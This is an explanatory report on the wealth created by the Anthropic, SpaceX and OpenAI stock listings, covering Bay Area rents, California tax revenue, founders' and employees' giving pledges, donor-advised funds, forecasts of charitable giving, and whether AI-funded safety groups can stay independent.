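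Eviction notices in San Francisco rose 44% in a year, according to Rent Board figures reported in Main Street Independent's *San Francisco eviction notices rise 44% as AI boom reshapes rents* (2026). Some notices follow a tenant's breach of the lease, and not every notice leads to an eviction, so the figure doesn't show how many people lost their homes to richer tenants. The city has declared a "rent emergency" and is introducing two laws to protect tenants, according to KQED's *After Declaring a ‘Rent Emergency,’ San Francisco Is Bringing in New Tenant*.

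### Will staff fund the next start-ups?

Money from one successful technology company has often financed the next. Musk put much of what he made from the sale of PayPal in 2002 into SpaceX, and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of Anthropic's first investors. Former employees can be useful investors because they understand the technology and know which engineers are good. They often invest small sums before a company has enough to show a venture capital fund.

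Peter Epstein, a managing director at the investment firm Allocate, said many Facebook employees founded companies or started venture funds after the company's 2012 IPO (Gioino, 2026, *This summer's hottest IPOs are minting a new class*). He thought SpaceX's staff could do the same in defence and space technology. Allocate helps wealth managers put clients' money into private investments, so it would gain if he is right.

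There is little public evidence of how much staff at the three companies have invested in start-ups so far. A US start-up that raises money privately usually files a notice with the Securities and Exchange Commission giving the amount and the number of investors, but it doesn't have to name them. The best-known cases, such as Tom Mueller's Impulse Space, are of people who left to found companies, which is little evidence of how many colleagues invested in companies founded by others.

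The sums could still be large. If each of Anthropic's 598 centimillionaires invested $1 million, they could make almost 6,000 investments of $100,000. That would help many small companies get started, though most would probably fail. Most of this money can't be invested until lock-ups end in 2027. Start-ups that hire in San Francisco would also add to the competition for housing.

### How much tax will California collect?

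Facebook's IPO shows that forecasts of this kind can be badly wrong. In May 2012, three days before the listing, California's government expected $1.9 billion of revenue from it over 13 months, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *LAO commentary on Facebook IPO and state revenue forecasts* (2012). The office forecast $2.1 billion, assuming the shares would rise from $38 to $45 within six months. It warned of a large margin of error but thought revenue was more likely to exceed expectations than to fall short.

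Facebook's shares instead fell to about $20 (Adweek, *California Watches Projected Tax Revenues From Facebook IPO Sink With Stock Price*). California received about $1.3 billion in tax revenue, most of it from the company's founder, Mark Zuckerberg (The Fiscal Times, *Big Tech IPOs Set to Deliver Tax Windfall in California*, 2019).

California was more careful this time. Its revised budget in May 2026 mentioned the three listings as a possible source of extra revenue but did not explicitly adjust for them, according to Sisney's *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates*.

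Facebook's $1.3 billion was 1.25% of its valuation at the IPO. The same percentage of Anthropic's valuation would be about $19 billion. The Next Web's *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* gives three reasons to distrust such sums:

- Many SpaceX employees paid tax on their RSUs as they vested, years before the listing.
- Staff had already sold stock, and paid tax on it, in tender offers.
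- Shareholders can borrow against their shares instead of selling them, and so put off the tax.

The first two reasons mostly affect when the state gets its money. They apply much less to Anthropic, whose staff had sold little and whose outstanding RSUs had not yet vested. Borrowing can reduce the total it collects, but this only helps people who already own shares, not those who hold RSUs or unexercised options.

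Anthropic's outstanding awards, worth $227 billion, give a better estimate of California's tax revenue than the company's valuation does. If staff paid the state's top rate of 13.3% on the full amount, California would collect about $30 billion over several years, or about $15 billion if the share price halved. Both figures would be lower if some staff work outside California or give stock to charity.

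California already depends heavily on technology shares for tax revenue. Stock pay at ten large technology companies, not counting Anthropic, accounts for about $14 billion a year, or 13%, of the income tax that California employers withhold. *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), from the Legislative Analyst's Office, projects a deficit of $2 billion for that year and larger ones afterwards. The office thinks the stock market boom looks like a speculative bubble and estimates that a crash would produce deficits of more than $30 billion a year.

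California could therefore lose as much in one bad year as Anthropic's awards might bring in over several. The office recommends putting any unexpected revenue into reserves or using it to repay debt. In 2019, H.D. Palmer of the state's finance department said that IPOs, like rainbows, "don't last for very long."

San Francisco has no income tax of its own, so it gains less directly than the state. Property tax is based on what the new owner paid, so it brings in more when an expensive home is sold, and newly rich residents also pay sales tax. In 2012, California's Legislative Analyst's Office expected such gains from Facebook's listing to be noticeable in some Bay Area communities but insignificant for the state.

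### What happened to the billionaire tax?

In November 2026, Californians rejected Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on the wealth of residents worth more than $1 billion, by 52.8% to 47.2% (Hwang, 2026, *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*). A health workers' union had proposed the tax, mainly to pay for healthcare after federal cuts, and said it would raise $100 billion. Opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one.

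Governor Gavin Newsom and the state's largest teachers' union also opposed the tax, arguing that a single payment would not solve the state's budget problems. Others warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their future income tax.

Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets, according to ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026). Only another public vote can undo the ban. The union has talked about trying again in 2028. In the same election, voters indefinitely extended a higher income tax that pays for education and applies to people earning more than about $371,000 a year.

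Proposition 40 would have taxed almost none of the newly rich employees. Someone with $100 million of Anthropic stock would have owed nothing. The seven founders' stakes were worth about $19.9 billion each at the IPO price, and if the tax had applied to them, the founders would have owed around $7 billion in total. The income tax extension will affect far more staff, because stock that counts as wages can easily raise an engineer's income above $371,000.

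### Does broad ownership make the wealth less unequal?

In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". As Fore explained, Amodei compared the AI boom with the Gilded Age of the late nineteenth century, when the oil magnate John D. Rockefeller's fortune equaled about 2% of the US economy. The same share today would be roughly $600 billion, and Musk already has about $900 billion. Amodei argued that people at the forefront of the boom should be willing to give away wealth and power. He and his co-founders have pledged to donate 80% of their stakes.

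People usually reply that these companies spread their gains more widely than most, and Anthropic's figures support this. Nearly all its staff were paper millionaires at the IPO, a far higher proportion than at Google. Together they had $227 billion in awards, compared with about $139 billion for the founders.

The reply is weaker for SpaceX, where most employees are not millionaires. At the IPO price, Musk's gain on his options was worth more than all the other outstanding awards combined.

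Even at Anthropic, broad stock ownership reduces inequality only among employees. The company's 5,100 millionaires are fewer than one in a thousand Bay Area residents. A nurse in San Francisco gets none of the stock, but she pays the higher rent if she has to move.

Housing may become more expensive if the wealth is spread among staff than if it stays with the founders. One person with $50 billion might buy a few mansions, whereas 5,000 people with $10 million each could all be looking for a family home in the same city. But the employees would also pay more tax, because they can't put it off as easily as a founder who already owns his shares and can hold them for decades.

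## How much of the money will be given away, and to what?

Anthropic's founders and staff have promised to give away stock worth about $130 billion at the latest price, and matching gifts from the company could add about $46 billion. But the founders can still change their minds, and little of the stock can reach a charity before spring 2027. The highest forecasts of how much donors will then give each year are several times the lowest.

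### Do the founders' pledges bind them?

Anthropic's seven founders have each pledged 80% of their equity to philanthropic causes. Sataua (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that Dario Amodei set out the pledge in his January essay and the company repeated it in its October filing. The founders held about 1.69 billion shares, so the pledge covers about 1.35 billion. Those shares were worth $79 billion at the last private price, $112 billion at the IPO price and $111 billion at the 24 November close of $81.91.

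The pledges are not legally binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's filing calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give or to whom. Their lock-up can last until November 2027, though some of their shares may be released around May.

Keeping their pledge would greatly reduce the founders' wealth, but each would still have about $4 billion of stock, and together they would keep control of the company. A special share gives the founders jointly 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, and Sataua explained that a founder needs to keep only 2% of their original voting shares to have a say in how the founders cast those votes.

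### How does Anthropic match its employees' gifts?

Anthropic matches employees' equity donations, giving three shares for each one donated by longer-serving staff and one for each one donated by newer staff. Canelakes reported that about half the staff take part.

The company reportedly offered the three-for-one match on up to half of an employee's equity until 2024. People who joined later were offered a one-for-one match on up to a quarter of their equity, while earlier staff kept their old terms. If an employee with $20 million of stock pledges the maximum, charities get $40 million under the old terms, including the match, and $10 million under the new ones.

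TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion of stock, which would draw about $53 billion in matching shares, with both valued at $95 a share. That implies roughly 240 million pledged shares and 560 million matching ones. At the 24 November price, the pledged shares were worth $20 billion and the matching shares $46 billion. With about 2.3 matching shares for each pledged share, about two thirds of the pledged shares probably qualify for the three-for-one match, which would mean that most of this money comes from people who joined early.

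Half the staff pledged shares, a high participation rate, but their 240 million shares equal less than a tenth of the 2.8 billion options and RSUs outstanding at the listing.

Other shareholders bear the cost of the match, because the extra shares dilute their stakes. Weinberg reported in *Anthropic’s Big Charity Bill for Shareholders* that Anthropic showed prospective investors a large non-cash expense for its giving. Anthropic pays the match in non-voting Class N shares, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). These generally turn into ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an outsider, so a charity should be able to sell them on Nasdaq.

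Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, 5% of the company, into a Public Benefit Fund that it owns. The board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the IPO price, so the shares would have to reach about $124.50 before the board could add more. The company has not said when the fund will start paying out.

### Giving stock at OpenAI and SpaceX

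An employee of a private company usually needs the company's consent to transfer shares, even to a charity. An OpenAI employee doesn't need that consent to sell shares in a tender offer and donate the cash, but may owe tax on the sale. SpaceX's lock-up also applies to charities that receive shares from staff, but from 9 December they can sell donated shares as soon as they receive them.

The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has the largest charitable stake in OpenAI, about 26% of the company. Its money does not come from employees, but most forecasts of "AI philanthropy" include it.

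### Why give shares instead of cash?

A donor who gives shares she has held for more than a year pays no tax on their gain, and neither does the charity when it sells them. If she sells first, she owes the tax and has less to give. The table uses the example of a Californian who pays the top tax rates and owns $1 million of shares, all of it gain.

| What she does | She keeps | Charities receive |
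|---|---|---|
| Sells and keeps the cash | $629,000 | $0 |
| Sells, then gives the cash | $0 | $629,000 |
| Gives the shares, with no match | $0 | $1 million |
| Gives the shares, with a one-for-one match | $0 | $2 million |
| Gives the shares, with a three-for-one match | $0 | $4 million |

She can also deduct the gift from her taxable income, though the table doesn't include this deduction. US law limits it to a percentage of her income each year, but she can carry the rest forward for up to five years.

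The tax saving is smaller for much of the stock that Anthropic's staff hold, because RSUs and most options are taxed as wages first, even if the employee donates the shares the next day. The deduction may offset only part of that tax, so an employee who wants to donate most of her stock may have to sell some to pay the rest.

### How does a donor-advised fund work?

A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity that exists to hold and pass on other people's donations. The donor puts in shares, gets a tax deduction that year and can't take the shares back. The charity legally owns the shares and normally sells them. The donor later recommends grants to working charities, and the charity holding the account nearly always approves them.

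A donor-advised fund suits someone who becomes rich in a single year. An engineer with $10 million of taxable income in 2027 can take the deduction while her tax rate is highest, then spend years deciding what to support. Anthropic works with several providers of these funds, including Daffy.

US private foundations must pay out about 5% of their assets a year, but donor-advised funds have no minimum. *The third wave of American philanthropy* (Ransohoff, 2026), a widely read essay by an executive at the payments company Stripe, puts the average payout from donor-advised funds at 20% to 25% a year, against 5% to 9% for foundations. Many accounts could still pay out almost nothing, despite the high average. Even an account that granted 20% of its balance every year, with no investment growth, would hold about a third of the money after five years.

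Adam Nash, chief executive of Daffy, which wants AI workers' accounts, told Pollard that he expects these workers to give sooner than earlier donors because they already see what the technology is doing. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy at the Urban Institute, also expected more urgency, but said few technology executives had "actually managed to empty the safe".

### How much could donors give each year?

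Ransohoff made the best-known forecast of this giving in May. She counted $220 billion for the OpenAI Foundation, $90 billion for Anthropic's founders and $60 billion for its staff, including the match, for a total of $370 billion. She assumed the donors would want to spend 10% of that a year, or $37 billion. If the companies doubled in value and the donors spent 15%, the annual figure would be around $100 billion. For comparison, Americans gave $617 billion to all charities in 2025.

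The table repeats her calculation with newer figures and adds the Public Benefit Fund, which Anthropic announced in October. The calculation assumes that OpenAI is worth $1.25 trillion and that the OpenAI Foundation still owns 26% of it.

| Source | Value | 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' pledges | $111 billion | $11.1 billion |
| Staff pledges | $20 billion | $2.0 billion |
| Anthropic's match | $46 billion | $4.6 billion |
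| Public Benefit Fund | $69 billion | $6.9 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $325 billion | $32.5 billion |
| Total | $571 billion | $57.1 billion |

That is within the range of $50 billion to $100 billion a year given in *Putting the AI Windfall to Work*, a series of articles from the Center for Global Development, a think tank. But more than half of the total depends on the OpenAI Foundation. Quartz reported in June that the foundation planned to distribute at least $1 billion over the next year. If it gave only $1 billion a year, the total would drop to about $26 billion.

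The 10% rate is doubtful for the founders as well. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that in earlier waves of new wealth, rich people gave away only about 1% to 1.5% a year, despite public campaigns to make them give more. Ransohoff's rate applies only to money already meant for charity, but a pledge that can be revoked is still private wealth, and this is the weak point in her forecast. At 1.5% of everything they own, the founders would give about $2 billion a year instead of $11 billion.

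Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), by an adviser to donors, is sceptical for a similar reason. People outside professional philanthropy had earlier been excited about the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away most of their wealth, and about the billions already in donor-advised funds. Anthropic's match is a reason to expect better from its staff, because an employee who gives nothing also forfeits the company's contribution.

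### Which causes are likely to benefit?

Many of Anthropic's early staff have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out which donations do the most good. Its main causes are global health, animal welfare and reducing the risks of advanced AI. *Preparing for a Flush Future*, a February post on the movement's forum, predicted that a disproportionate share of the donated equity would go to causes like these.

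Some forum writers have estimated how much money will go to AI safety. One roughly guessed that good safety work would eventually receive 17% of the founders' stakes and 14% of the staff's stock, but warned readers not to rely on this. The writer also assumed that staff had pledged 65% of their stock, far more than TechCrunch's estimate implies. Applying the same proportions to TechCrunch's figures gives about $14 billion from staff and the match, and $24 billion from the founders, or $3.8 billion a year if spread over ten years. The same writer estimated donations to AI safety nonprofits in 2026 at about $1.6 billion.

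Global health groups are already planning for more money. Coefficient Giving, the grantmaker that Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, founded, raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion in July, partly because it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". GiveWell finds and funds cost-effective health programmes. Ransohoff put its budget at about $500 million a year. If staff gave GiveWell a tenth of their pledged and matched stock, spread over ten years, the gifts would more than double that budget.

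The few known gifts from individuals are much smaller. Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research into wild animal welfare, has received about $100,000 from one Anthropic employee and $50,000 from another, and is discussing gifts worth millions (Kanchwala, 2026, *Here's What Anthropic Employees Plan To Do With Their Wealth*). Kanchwala was summarising a New York Times report in which wealth managers said clients were mostly asking about houses, furniture and helping relatives.

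Anthropic itself has so far promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, $200 million for work on AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers at nonprofits. Its Public Benefit Fund could also give money directly to groups of people, such as workers affected by AI.

### Can charities use this much money well?

"Deploying philanthropic capital is hard," Kumar Garg, who runs the nonprofit Renaissance Philanthropy, told Pollard. Ransohoff agreed. She calculated that $50 billion a year would pay for 100 organisations the size of GiveWell, which she said don't exist. Some of her readers thought she had overlooked existing organisations. One predicted in a reply that donors would search for talent and overlook the people already doing the work.

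Cash transfers are probably the easiest kind of giving to expand. GiveDirectly sends money to poor households by mobile phone, so the limits on its growth are practical, such as the supply of phones. It offers a phone for about $15 to recipients who need one, and this year it raised investment to secure many more phones.

Money is harder to spend well on AI safety, because a new research group needs experienced researchers and a capable leader, and few people qualify. A sudden rise in funding could also attract weak projects and even fraud. Some forum writers reply that safety groups could usefully spend tens of billions of dollars on computing power and have AI systems do much of the research. They admit that hardly anyone has worked out how to do this, and that enough chips may not be for sale. Donors who expect very powerful AI within a few years have more reason to accept some waste now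 than those who expect it later, who have time to build organisations first.

Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, funded many effective altruist projects until the exchange collapsed in 2022. He is now serving 25 years for fraud. *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, a personal essay, compares the present mood among effective altruists with that period, when easy money lowered standards. The comparison is about how recipients behave, since Anthropic's shares are not the proceeds of fraud. But a charity that hires staff because donors have pledged stock could still be in trouble if the share price halved.

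### Can groups funded by AI wealth criticise AI companies?

Some safety organisations test Anthropic's models or campaign for laws that would restrict it. If Anthropic's staff became their main donors, these organisations might soften their criticism to avoid losing the money, even if no donor threatened to withdraw it. Donors also tend to fund work they already believe in, and most people who chose to work at Anthropic think that building advanced AI can be justified. Several forum writers therefore expect the money to go to technical research, leaving little for campaigns to halt AI development.

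A donor whose wealth is in Anthropic stock also has a financial conflict of interest, because a damaging report about the company could reduce what she has to give. A donor-advised fund removes part of this conflict if it sells the shares promptly.

Anthropic's defenders reply that its leaders have said they would expect to slow down or pause if rival developers verifiably did the same. Anthropic has also given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. That donation is evidence that the company will fund campaigns for regulation it favours, but staff donations to groups that want Anthropic to stop regardless of what its rivals do would be stronger evidence of tolerance.

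AI safety groups already depend heavily on one funder with a connection to Anthropic. By the forum estimate, Coefficient Giving supplies about $1.2 billion of this year's $1.6 billion, and Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic. He and Tuna moved their stake into a nonprofit last year so that they would not profit personally, a spokesperson told The New York Times. Gifts from hundreds of employees with their own accounts and opinions could make these groups less dependent on a single grantmaker, although nearly all the new donors would own the same stock.

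Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists had learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. Avoiding this is easier for a charity with many possible supporters than for a small group that evaluates AI models. Such a group could refuse money from staff of the companies it tests, or limit how much of its budget comes from them and publish the amounts. Refusing would protect its independence best, but might leave it unable to match the salaries AI companies offer the same researchers.
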